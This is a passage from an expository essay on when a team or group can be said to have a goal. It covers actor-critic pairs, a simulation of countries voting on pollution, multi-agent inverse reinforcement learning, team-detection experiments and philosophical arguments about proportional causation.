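Suppose the chances are again 0.2 and 0.7, but the critic predicts 0.2 and 0.1. The actor takes the first action because its prediction is higher. The critic's prediction for that action is correct, so neither part can do better by changing alone. The pair is stuck with an average reward of 0.2 when the second action would give 0.7, much like the pair at (0, 0) in the two-choice game. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) describes the same danger in training, where an actor that follows a wrong critic may never explore enough for the critic to correct itself.

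In larger problems, some error is normal. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact difference between what one common kind of actor maximizes and the true cumulative reward. The difference equals the critic's error, averaged over the situations and actions that the actor's policy produces. With a single step, this is the average reward minus the average prediction. For the stuck pair, the difference is 0 under its current policy but would be 0.6 if the actor took the second action. A critic can therefore show no error on the actions the pair takes and still keep the pair from taking the better one. Wen and colleagues found that correcting for the difference can make existing algorithms learn faster and perform better.

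It also matters which part anticipates the other. Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss this for the actor and critic, but the answer follows from their definition of a first mover. An actor that chose as a first mover would expect the critic to learn the correct prediction for either action, so it would take the second. A critic that chose as a first mover would steer the actor towards the reward that is easiest to predict. If a reward of 1 arrives with probability p, and 0 otherwise, the lowest possible average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first action and 0.21 for the second. The critic would therefore predict 0.2 for the first action and something lower for the second, and the pair would earn 0.2. First-mover choice made the two-choice pair act as one agent, but if the critic chose this way, the actor and critic would no longer act as one.

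### Five countries vote on pollution

The second system is a simulation with five countries of 99, 107, 180, 202 and 412 citizens. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, q, but everyone is also affected by the world total, Q. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ².

The first term is a benefit from the country's own pollution, and the other two are costs. The simulation draws each citizen's parameters at random, with a between 0.35 and 0.65, b between 7 and 13 divided by the country's population, and d between 0.01 and 0.03. An intervention lowers each citizen's a by λ, which is between 0 and 0.1, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might.

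Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether one can replace the citizens of each country with a single agent that has a utility function of the same form:

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ².

If every country best-responds to the others, its pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Suppose every citizen's parameters are in the middle of their ranges. A country of 100 citizens then follows the rule q = 2.5 − 0.2Q. The world total is 8.33, of which this country contributes 0.83. If a tax lowers a from 0.5 to 0.4 for everyone in this country only, its rule becomes q = 2.0 − 0.2Q. Its pollution falls to 0.37, but the total falls only to 8.17, because the other countries respond by polluting more.

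The equilibrium depends only on the ratios α = A/B and δ = D/B. A single observation is not enough to determine both, so Jørgensen and colleagues assume that interventions on citizens change α but not δ. They first estimate each country's δ by measuring how its pollution changes with the world total across ten interventions that do not change its own citizens. Then they train a neural network to compute each country's α from all 1,000 values of λ, adjusting the network until the equilibrium of the five-agent model matches the outcome of the votes. They use 1,000 interventions for training and another 500 for testing.

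They tried three voting rules. Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their utility functions, and payments between them make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for. Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen as dictator.

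The table gives the average absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the level without any intervention.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

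### What a small error shows

The VCG result was certain in advance because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form, with A, B and D as the sums of the citizens' parameters. The country model is therefore an exact abstraction, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect training. The example still shows how a country can have a goal that none of its citizens has, since the sum need not match any citizen's preferences.

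Median voting is a more informative case. If the same citizen always cast the median vote, the country would act exactly as that citizen wanted. But a tax or a change in other countries' pollution can make somebody else the median voter, which may change both α and δ. The model still removed 93 percent of the baseline error in the largest country and 78 percent in the country of 107, where it did worst. Voting on a single quantity is a favorable case, though, because each citizen has one preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. On other questions, majority preferences can be inconsistent.

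Even a very small error would not prove that a country has a goal, because the equation for a country's pollution can be solved for α:

α = 2(q + δQ).

For any pollution levels, some set of α values makes them an equilibrium. For example, an official could ignore everyone's wishes and set pollution at one hundredth of the number of citizens whose λ is above 0.05. A flexible enough network could learn the α that reproduces this rule, and the country would appear to pursue a goal that changes with every tax.

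Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face the same problem. They use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and often train a mapping between the two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object.

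Restricting the mapping helps but may not be enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. Even a linear mapping can combine this neuron with the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are". Experiments with the mapping would then wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose the verb. The researchers found mappings of this kind in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that matching behavior under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

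The voting model does have one important restriction. δ stays fixed, so a country must respond to the rest of the world in the same way before and after a tax. But the network takes all 1,000 citizens as input, so it can use the preferences of people in one country to set another country's α. Letting each country's α depend only on its own citizens would be a stricter test. The baseline is also weak because it leaves out the interventions. Under VCG voting, pollution is a linear function of the values of λ, so with enough data an ordinary regression could predict it perfectly without attributing a goal to anyone.

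The test interventions came from the same distribution as the training ones, and the citizens were the same throughout, so the results show how well the model handles taxes similar to those it was trained on. The method builds on *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), which trains simple models to stand in for simulations that need a lot of computing. That paper averages a model's error over a chosen distribution of interventions, because policymakers care about some interventions more than others. Earlier work on approximate abstraction used the largest error over all interventions. An average is sensible for forecasting the effects of taxes, but a rare intervention that the country model gets badly wrong could still show that the country is not one agent.

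Holding one country's pollution fixed would be a better test of the others' goals. With all parameters in the middle of their ranges, forcing the largest country to stop polluting should make a country of 100 raise its pollution from 0.83 to 1.15. This prediction uses the α and δ already estimated, so the network could not adjust a country's goal to fit the result. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such models to study how one country would react to another's policy, but they present the simulation as a proof of concept and did not run this test.

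### The random dictator

These countries may still be agents despite the poor random dictator result. Once the lottery has picked a dictator, the country has a definite goal, that citizen's utility function, which has exactly the form the model requires. The next lottery will probably give the country a different goal. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of learning a mapping for this voting rule, and they had already tried to help the model by setting δ to the average of the citizens' own ratios. Estimating δ by regression would have been misleading, because a dictator who wants more pollution raises both the country's level and the world total.

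A rough calculation from the parameter ranges suggests that a forecaster who knew every citizen's preferences, but not the results of the lotteries, would still have a total error of about 4.6. The baseline's error was 4.645, so even the best possible model could have improved on it only slightly. The network did worse than the baseline, probably because it learned accidental patterns from the lotteries in its training data. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a country with a changing goal from one that sets its pollution at random.

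Telling the model who the dictators are would separate the two cases, because it could then predict exactly what a dictator's country does, while no such information would help it predict a country that picks a number at random. An experimenter could also keep the same dictators, change other countries' pollution, and check whether each country responds as its dictator would want.

A third possibility is to compare distributions of outcomes instead of single outcomes, as the definition of abstraction does. A model in which each country draws its utility function at random from those of its citizens would exactly match the distribution of voting outcomes. It would describe each country as a single agent within each lottery, but one with no lasting goal from one lottery to the next.

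## Inferring a team's goal from what it does

In the voting simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues knew what form each country's utility function should take and only had to estimate its numbers. Somebody who watches a real team usually has to work out the goal itself. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of this problem. Researchers in this field start from a policy and ask which utility functions would make it optimal, the reverse of training a program on a known reward. (MEG addresses a different question, since it measures how goal-directed behavior is rather than which goal lies behind it.)

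### Why behavior does not determine a goal

Behavior alone never singles out one utility function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. First, a constant utility function makes any behavior optimal. Second, rescaling a function or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behavior is optimal. Third, two functions may lead to the same behavior in the one environment where the observer has watched the agent, but to different behavior elsewhere.

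Experiments can resolve only the last ambiguity. Each environment gives the observer a set of linear inequalities that the utility function must satisfy, and she keeps the functions that satisfy all of them. Amin and Singh prove that if she can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, a few environments are enough to recover the function up to its scale and an added constant. A constant function satisfies the inequalities from every environment, so they require a method to succeed only for agents whose utility is not constant.

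### Several players and several equilibria

When the observer studies a group, she also may not know who is teamed with whom, and she sees only one of the equilibria the members could have reached.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the *feasible reward set*, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed joint policy is an equilibrium. Its running example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after either a stag or a hare. In one version, which is the two-choice game with a larger prize, they earn 3 each if both choose the stag, 1 each if both choose the hare, and nothing if they choose differently.

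Suppose the observer sees both hunters go for the stag. She learns that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. This gives her one inequality per hunter and leaves the other payoffs unconstrained. The table shows two sets of payoffs that Freihaut and Ramponi give as feasible, with hunter 1's payoff first in each pair.

| Outcome | Actual payoffs | Feasible set A | Feasible set B |
|---|---|---|---|
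| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only hunter 1 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only hunter 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomizing | Both matches | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag, and both mismatches |

Set A removes one of the real game's equilibria, and set B turns mismatches into equilibria. An observer who adopted either set could explain everything she saw and still badly mispredict what the hunters would do after a disturbance. For a single agent, all optimal policies earn the same, so which one the observer sees matters less.

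Even the set of feasible payoffs can be impossible to learn from samples. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this set can change abruptly when a player goes from never using an option to using it very rarely. If a member never picks 0, the observer can conclude that 0 is no better than 1. But if the member picks 0 once in a million rounds and the play is an exact equilibrium, the two options must be equally good. The observer can't reliably tell these cases apart from any fixed number of rounds. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume either that every option a player uses has some minimum probability, or that play is only approximately an equilibrium.

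### What noisy players reveal

Freihaut and Ramponi's solution is to study soft-optimal players, who act as if they valued some randomness for its own sake. In a game with one round, their choices satisfy

Σ ν(b)·R(a, b) = λ·log μ(a) + constant.

Here μ(a) is how often the player picks option a, ν(b) is how often the partner picks b, R is the player's reward, and λ is the weight on randomness. The sum runs over the partner's options. How often a player picks an option therefore shows how good the option is on average against this partner, but not how good it is against each of the partner's options.

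In the two-choice game with λ = 1, each member picks 1 about 80.4 percent of the time. From this, the observer can infer that picking 1 is worth 1.41 more on average than picking 0. The shared payoff would produce this difference, since 0.804 × 2 − 0.196 × 1 = 1.41, but a private preference for 1, worth 1.41 whatever the partner does, would produce the same difference.

Freihaut and Ramponi's main positive result bounds how much data an observer needs to estimate the feasible set for such players. The observer needs samples of the players' choices in every state and of how each combination of actions changes the state. The bound grows with the number of possible action combinations, so it is exponential in the number of players. It also grows with the inverse fourth power of the lowest probability with which any player picks an option. Halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16,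 so the bound is especially large for a well-practiced team that almost never errs.

They can determine the rewards themselves, up to a constant, only under the stronger assumptions that the game is zero-sum and that each reward is the sum of one term for each player's action. The two-choice game meets neither condition, because its payoff depends on whether the picks match.

They also assume that randomness leaves the game with a single equilibrium, but in the two-choice game this is true only with enough randomness. There is one equilibrium when λ = 1. When λ = 1/4, the members may settle into picking 1 either more than 99.9 percent of the time or about 2.4 percent of the time, so the observer again sees one of several possible equilibria.

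### Changing the partner

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that in some of these games, no method that observes only one fixed pair of policies can reliably find a nearly optimal policy for the leader, however many rounds it observes. They instead let the leader vary its policy to learn about the follower. The leader's loss from using the inferred reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of interactions, and they prove that no method can do much better. One test case is a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers have to learn what poachers want.

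The two-choice game shows why a second partner policy helps. Let x be what a member gains by picking 1 instead of 0 when its partner picks 1, and y the gain when its partner picks 0. When the partner picks 1 with probability 0.804, the observer learns that 0.804x + 0.196y = 1.41. If she then makes the partner always pick 0, the member picks 1 only 26.9 percent of the time, which gives y = −1 and therefore x = 2. This rules out the private liking for 1, under which x and y would be equal.

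However, x and y compare only outcomes that a member can choose between alone. They do not show whether the member prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), because both members must change their actions to move between those outcomes. That preference determines which outcome is the team optimum, so an observer who knows exactly how each member responds to the other still cannot tell which it is. To learn this, the observer has to give the members a way to choose between the two matches, for example by letting them talk or letting one move first.

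### Three explanations of (0, 0)

Suppose an observer finds a pair settled at (0, 0) in the two-choice game. She considers three explanations:

- The members both want the stated payoff and are stuck at the lesser match.
- Each member privately likes picking 0 and does not care about the payoff.
- A planner chooses for the team, which values the stated payoff but gets an extra 2 from (0, 0). For this team (0, 0) is worth 3 and (1, 1) is worth 2.

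If she starts by giving the three explanations equal odds and thinks that members who want the stated payoff were equally likely to end up at either match, seeing (0, 0) lowers the probability that they are stuck from 1/3 to 1/5. The other two explanations rise to 2/5 each. Since the pair has settled, watching it for longer gives her no new evidence, and she has to change something to learn more.

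| Change | Stuck members | Members who like 0 | Team that prefers (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the payoff of (1, 1) from 2 to 4 | Stay at (0, 0) | Stay at (0, 0) | Moves to (1, 1) |
| Let the members talk first | Move to (1, 1) | Stay at (0, 0) | Stays at (0, 0) |
| Replace member 1 with a device that always picks 1, and announce it | Member 2 switches to 1 | Member 2 stays at 0 | Member 2 switches to 1 |

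Each change isolates a different explanation, and any two of them together separate all three. But a large raise in the payoff of (1, 1) might move stuck members just as it moves the team. If stuck members each pick 1 by mistake one time in ten, a raise to 4 leaves 0 as the better choice, since it earns 0.9 on average and 1 earns 0.4. A raise to 10 makes 1 the better choice. Talking can create the unity that the observer wanted to detect, because members who have agreed on (1, 1) may afterwards behave like a team.

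### Moving members between groups

Replacing members also helps when each has its own reward and may care about the others'. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, suppose that member i of a group of n acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is its own reward, the sum runs over the other members, and λᵢ is its level of altruism (not the weight on randomness). A purely selfish member has λ = 0, and one that wants to harm others has a negative λ. If every member of a pair has λ = 1, both maximize the same total, so a shared reward is a special case.

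Watching one group may not be enough to separate what a member wants for itself from what it wants for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each member in two sufficiently different groups is enough to recover λ exactly and the members' own rewards up to a constant. They assume that the members play soft-optimally and know each other's rewards.

In the main test, simulated agents played random three-player games in groups drawn from a pool of four. The best method's error for altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another method did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), so a single group can be informative.

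They also simulated three slightly antisocial Overcooked chefs, two of whom worked each shift. Observing all three pairings instead of one reduced the error in estimating the chefs' altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, and the error in estimating their own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. This method could show whether the members want the same thing, but not whether they act as a single agent.

### Who is teamed with whom?

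*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) makes the level of description, team or individual, part of each hypothesis. It builds each hypothesis, called a *composable team hierarchy*, from three operations. The first finds a single agent's best response. The second, *joint planning*, treats a set of agents as one team that maximizes the sum of their rewards, and gives each agent its part in the plan. The third, *replacement*, fixes some agents' policies and makes them part of the environment for the rest.

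An observer can combine these operations to form hypotheses. For example, hunter A may best-respond to a team of B and C, who are planning jointly against a simple version of A. The observer calculates how likely the moves she saw would be under each hypothesis, assuming that agents usually but not always choose well, and updates the hypotheses' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Shum and colleagues compared this method with human judgments in two experiments, with 37 participants in the United States. Participants watched nine scenes on a grid, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, split between the hunters who caught it, but at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment to catch it. Stags ran from nearby hunters, and any catch ended the game.

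In the first experiment, participants used a slider at three moments in each scene to rate how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating, which gave 81 average ratings. The model's probabilities followed these ratings closely, whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none were. A single move often revealed who was cooperating, but one reversal could change that impression. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one went for a hare at the last moment, and the participants' ratings and the model's probabilities both changed quickly.

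The model matched people's judgments more closely when it averaged over all the hypotheses than when it used only the most likely one. People were more cautious than the model in most scenes, but in one scene they were quicker to see cooperation. Giving cooperation a higher prior probability brought the model closer to people's judgments in that scene.

In the second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at more than 0.7. A rival model without joint planning, in which each hunter best-responds to less sophisticated versions of the others, did significantly worse.

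These results show that people's judgments about which hunters are a team match the model's, but not that either is correct. Cooperating hunters also had to converge on the same square, so participants may have judged teams only by who was moving together. Shum and colleagues suggest using doors and buttons in later experiments so that teammates would not need to meet. They also note that the computation scales poorly with the number of agents.

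### Treating the pair as one agent

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and fixes the level in advance. It models a person and a robot assistant in a maze with locked doors, colored keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems and may instruct the robot, for example to unlock the blue door. The robot can carry keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems.

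A full model would have to include what the robot believes about the person's goal and how the person chooses words to correct those beliefs. Ying and colleagues instead treat the pair as a single mind with one goal g and one joint plan. The observer's probability for each goal is then

P(g | u, a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) · P(u | plan for g) · P(a₁ | plan for g) · P(a₂ | plan for g),

where u is the instruction, and a₁ and a₂ are the two sequences of actions. The language model GPT-3 supplies the probability of the wording. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a single mind would have no need to give itself instructions. They defend the model as a cheap approximation that spares the observer from reasoning about what each agent thinks the other is thinking.

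The experiment had 120 participants in the United States. Half saw animations with the instructions, and half saw the same animations without them. Each participant saw 10 of the 20 animations and, at four or five points in each one, selected all the gems they thought were likely to be the goal.

| | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between model and participants | 0.965 | 0.925 |
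| Participants' probability for the true goal at the start | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Model's probability for the true goal at the start | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Participants' probability for the true goal at the end | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Model's probability for the true goal at the end | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the model did not use the instructions, its correlation with the participants who had seen them was only 0.87. The approximation thus works well for a pair that has one goal and a sensible plan, but it is less reliable when the agents behave less efficiently. Ying and colleagues noticed, for example, that a person standing still for a few extra steps could make the inference wrong.

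*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification to study everyday life. It treats two people as a joint "we-agent" that weighs what the pair wants against physical effort and social discomfort, which depends on how intimate an action is and how close the two people are. If two people bite from the same burrito although they could easily have cut it, they are probably close. If they had no knife, sharing it this way is weaker evidence that they are close. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured people's inferences about desires, physical surroundings and relationships. But the model treats closeness as part of the we-agent's situation, so even two strangers count as one agent.

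### The Imagined We

Ying and colleagues' second defense of their model is that it may describe how the robot itself reasons. This defense draws on the *Imagined We*, a theory of cooperation set out in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021). In ideal cooperation, a single mind would direct the members as if they were its limbs. No such mind exists, so each member imagines one. Each member infers what "we" must want from what we have done so far, then does its part. The minds they imagine may differ slightly, but can converge because the members see the same actions.

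In a two-choice game, two members each pick 0 or 1, and either match pays 1. Each member imagines a team that is aiming for one of the matches and whose members pick the right number nine times out of ten. If the first round ends at (1, 1), both members put the odds that the team is aiming for two 1s at 81 to 1, and they keep picking 1. After (0, 1), the evidence is balanced and they try again, whereas members who copied each other's last pick would keep mismatching.

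Team reasoning also has each member ask what the group should do, but here some members may not know the group's goal. The two members in the example come to act as one team without a planner. An experimenter could distinguish this from central planning by showing the two members different records of past rounds. They would then pursue different goals, each on behalf of the same imagined team, whereas a central planner would still give them compatible instructions.

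### One member at a time

An observer can infer a separate goal for each member instead of assuming that they form a team. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, shows how to split an N-agent problem into N single-agent problems. But each agent acts on what it thinks the others want, and teammates who have just met may be wrong.

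*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) describes a two-step method for inferring each team member's reward. It uses *theory of mind*, the ability to explain others' actions by their beliefs and desires. The observer first considers several possible reward profiles for each member and updates their probabilities as the task unfolds, as a teammate might. She then infers each member's reward, assuming that the member responded to these changing beliefs about its partner.

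They tested this on a simulated rescue team with a medic and an explorer, who had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. The data were 16 runs of 25 steps. When the method assumed that each agent's partner had the opposite of its real goals, the inferred rewards never settled. When it instead used three rough profiles of the partner (random behavior, attention only to its own tasks, and attention only to helping), the rewards settled, and agents given those rewards behaved much like the originals.

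The inferred rewards were less accurate. The method gave the medic a weight of 0.28 on evacuating victims, when the true weight was 0.63, and 0.26 on waiting, when the true weight was 0.03. The medic often waits because the explorer has to arrive before an evacuation, so the method attributes part of a joint plan to a personal taste for waiting. Saying that the members privately like 0 explains (0, 0) in the same way, by personal taste.

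*Socratic* (2025), a system for coaching human teams, also models each member separately. Each person has a hidden intent that can change during the task, and the system learns from practice sessions how intents affect actions. It can therefore represent teammates who are temporarily working on different plans.

### What would count against a team goal

A method can reject a team goal only if its hypotheses include an alternative.

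| Method | What the observer assumes | What would count against a team goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | The reward for each outcome | Moves that fit individual planning better than joint planning |
| Ying and colleagues | One mind with one of four goals | Nothing, unless she adds a rival model |
| Imagined We | Each member acts for an imagined team | Members who see the same actions but never converge on a goal |
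| Wu and colleagues | A separate reward for each member | Rewards that conflict, though different roles can also make rewards differ |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | A weight on the other members' rewards | Weights near or below zero |

The method of Shum and colleagues gives the clearest answer, but it requires knowing the rewards. In the two-choice game, it can compare two hypotheses about one member. Under individual planning, the member best-responds to a partner who picks at random, so picking 0 is worth 0.5 and picking 1 is worth 1. Under joint planning, the member values each pick by the best outcome the pair could still reach, so picking 0 is worth 1 and picking 1 is worth 2. With a rationality parameter of 1, the member picks 0 with probability 0.378 under individual planning and 0.269 under joint planning. Ten picks of 0 therefore favor individual planning by about 30 to 1, while ten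 picks of 1 favor joint planning by only about 5 to 1.

If the pair is a team that prefers (0, 0), those ten picks of 0 are misleading because the observer has given the team the wrong goal. Ying and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. An observer who applied it to the same record, with (0, 0) among the possible goals, would infer a team that wants (0, 0), even if the members were just stuck there. An observer who is unsure of both the level and the goal must consider every combination of the two, and needs experiments like those in the table of changes to tell them apart.

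When the agents are neural networks, their internal activity is another kind of evidence. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports a test in which the small language model Qwen3-0.6B read about four people, with no mention of teams. In some descriptions, Alice gave a report to Bob while Carol separately shared data with Dave. The test treated the model's internal representations of the four people as a network and split it where the connections were weakest. This method found the two pairs in all five runs. When all four people interacted equally, it found no consistent split. This shows that a model can represent teams it reads about. It is harder to say whether the same method could detect a goal that several models share, because each model's representation of who is working together could be wrong.

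## What to do when both levels predict, or neither does

After running these tests, an observer may find that they support a team-level goal and member-level goals equally well, or that they support neither. If she wants the tests to decide whose goal it is, she has to rely on an argument like this one:

- There is a set of interventions for which the team model and the member model both make predictions.
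- Over that set, one of the two models predicts better.
- Which model predicts better is a fact about the system and does not depend on the observer.
- The goal therefore belongs to the level that the better model describes.

All three premises can fail.

### Interventions that only one model covers

Both models of the two-choice game include the payoff rule, so both predict what the pair will do if somebody changes that rule. But an intervention on one member may have no counterpart in the team model. Jørgensen and colleagues set no general limits on how an observer translates interventions between levels, because they think the context should determine those limits. The observer is therefore fairly free to decide which experiments the team model has to account for.

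| Intervention | Does the member model cover it? | Does the team model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payoff rule | Yes | Yes |
| Fix both members' policies | Yes | Yes |
| Fix one member's policy | Yes | Only if the model lists which outcomes are still open |
| Pay one member a private bonus | Yes | No, unless the observer adds private interests |
| Stop the members from talking | Only if the model includes their talk | No |

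Suppose the pair is at (1, 1), and an experimenter holds member 2 at 0 and makes this known. Member 1 now earns 1 by picking 0 and nothing by picking 1, so the member model predicts a best response of 0. A team with a fixed joint plan would have member 1 keep picking 1. A team that replans around the constraint can still reach (0, 0), which pays 1, or (1, 0), which pays nothing, so it would have member 1 pick 0.

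The experiment can rule out the fixed plan, but it can't distinguish the replanning team from two separate members. To distinguish them, the experimenter can release member 2 and watch what happens next.

| Model | Member 1's pick while member 2 is held at 0 | The pair after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Two best-responding members | 0 | Stays at (0, 0) |
| Team with a fixed joint plan | 1 | Returns to (1, 1) |
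| Team that replans | 0 | Returns to (1, 1) |

The separate members stay at (0, 0) because neither gains by moving on its own. Releasing member 2 ends the intervention, so even a team model that could not represent the hold predicts what happens after the release.

An observer could also count every missing prediction against a model, but this would nearly always favor the member model, which covers more experiments because it contains more detail. A model of the members' brain cells or network weights covers even more, so the same rule would imply that the members have no goals either. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that some philosophers have argued that individual minds are made up of smaller agents, in which case no level is the natural place to look for agency.

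When both models make predictions, which one predicts better overall can depend on how often each experiment is run. Suppose a pair talks after a payoff swap and moves to (0, 0) in eight trials out of ten, and when one member is held at 0, the other always follows. The member model assumes that members best-respond and can't coordinate, so it predicts that they will stay put after a swap. It correctly predicts 20 percent of the swaps and all of the holds. A team model that plans for the posted payoffs but ignores holds correctly predicts 80 percent of the swaps and none of the holds. The team model does better overall only if swaps make up more than 62.5 percent of the experiments.

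A model of a replanning team would correctly predict 80 percent of the swaps and all of the holds, so it would outperform both other models whatever the mix of swaps and holds. When a verdict changes with the mix of experiments, it is worth looking for a better model before arguing about how to weight the experiments.

### When neither level does well

Two devices that always output 1 stay at (1, 1) after a payoff swap, as the member model predicts. When the experimenter holds one at 0, the other keeps outputting 1, as the fixed-plan model predicts. Each of these models predicts one result correctly, and the replanning-team model predicts neither. An observer who compares only these three models will find a tie between two goals, although the rule "always output 1" predicts both results.

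The comparison therefore also needs a model without a goal, like the device rules of Orseau and colleagues. Otherwise it would select the better of the team-level and member-level models even if both predict badly.

Poor predictions at both levels can also mean that the goal belongs to a smaller group within the team. In some of the hunting scenes that Shum and colleagues used, two of the three hunters worked together and the third hunted alone. Neither a model of one team nor a model of three separate hunters would predict those scenes well.

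### Accuracy, simplicity and stability

Sometimes the two levels predict equally well. In the pollution simulation, under the voting rule with payments for honest reporting (VCG), a model of 1,000 citizens and a model of five countries predict exactly the same pollution levels for every tax, so we can't choose between them based on accuracy.

When both levels predict the behavior, simplicity can favor one of them. The citizen model has 3,000 parameters in total, and the country model has 15. The country model is also useful when working out the citizens' equilibrium would take too much computing, or when nobody can run new experiments on the citizens. These advantages justify using the country model, but they give no reason to deny that the citizens have goals. Simplicity helps less when the members share a reward, because the members and the team then have the same utility function.

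Stability seems more relevant to whose goal it is. List and Spiekermann argue in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* that a social regularity needs a group-level explanation when it survives changes in the individuals who bring it about. A navy's blockade would probably pass this test, since new commanders would follow the same rules of engagement. The self-trained Overcooked pairs would mostly fail it, because they did so badly with a cook from another training run. A team-level goal may have predicted the original pair's play very well, but that goal depended on those two cooks.

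*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) discusses stability together with *conditional irrelevance*. Details are conditionally irrelevant if they make no further difference once the higher-level facts are given. In the VCG countries, citizens' individual benefits are conditionally irrelevant given their total. If one citizen's benefit from pollution rises by 0.05 and a compatriot's falls by 0.05, the total and the country's choice stay the same. Under median voting, the same change could alter the result, for example by moving the median voter.

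Members' strategies can make a group-level model unstable. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen points out that people who vote on connected questions may misreport their beliefs about the questions they care less about. Suppose a committee will adopt a plan if majorities find it both affordable and safe. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is affordable but unsafe, and Cleo thinks it is safe but unaffordable. If all three vote honestly, each question gets two yes votes and the plan passes, although only Ana wants it. Ben can stop it by falsely voting that it is unaffordable.

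An observer who treated the committee as a single agent with the members' real beliefs combined would have predicted the opposite result. If the plan is affordable, the committee has also adopted a false belief that only Cleo holds. Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, concludes that explanations of such groups should do without group agents. That seems too general, because whether group-level predictions fail depends partly on the voting rule. The VCG countries avoid the problem because their payments make honesty each citizen's best strategy.

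### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

Philosophers of causation have another way to choose a level, called *proportionality*. A proportional cause includes enough detail to account for its effect and no more. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks only at red things and is shown a crimson card, which it pecks. The card's redness seems a better candidate for the cause than its being crimson, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too.

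List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. F makes a difference to G if

- G is present in all relevantly similar situations where F is present, and
- G is absent in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. The difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition because 100 mg would not have worked, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second because 200 mg would also have worked.

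This definition also addresses a more basic doubt about whether a team's goal can cause anything. Nothing about a team can change unless something about its members or their arrangement changes, and facts about the members and their arrangement are already enough to cause whatever the team does. The team's goal may therefore seem to have nothing left to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this argument about minds and brains, and the assumption behind it is known as the *exclusion principle*. Under this principle, if a brain state is enough to cause an action, the intention that depends on that brain state is not a cause of the action.

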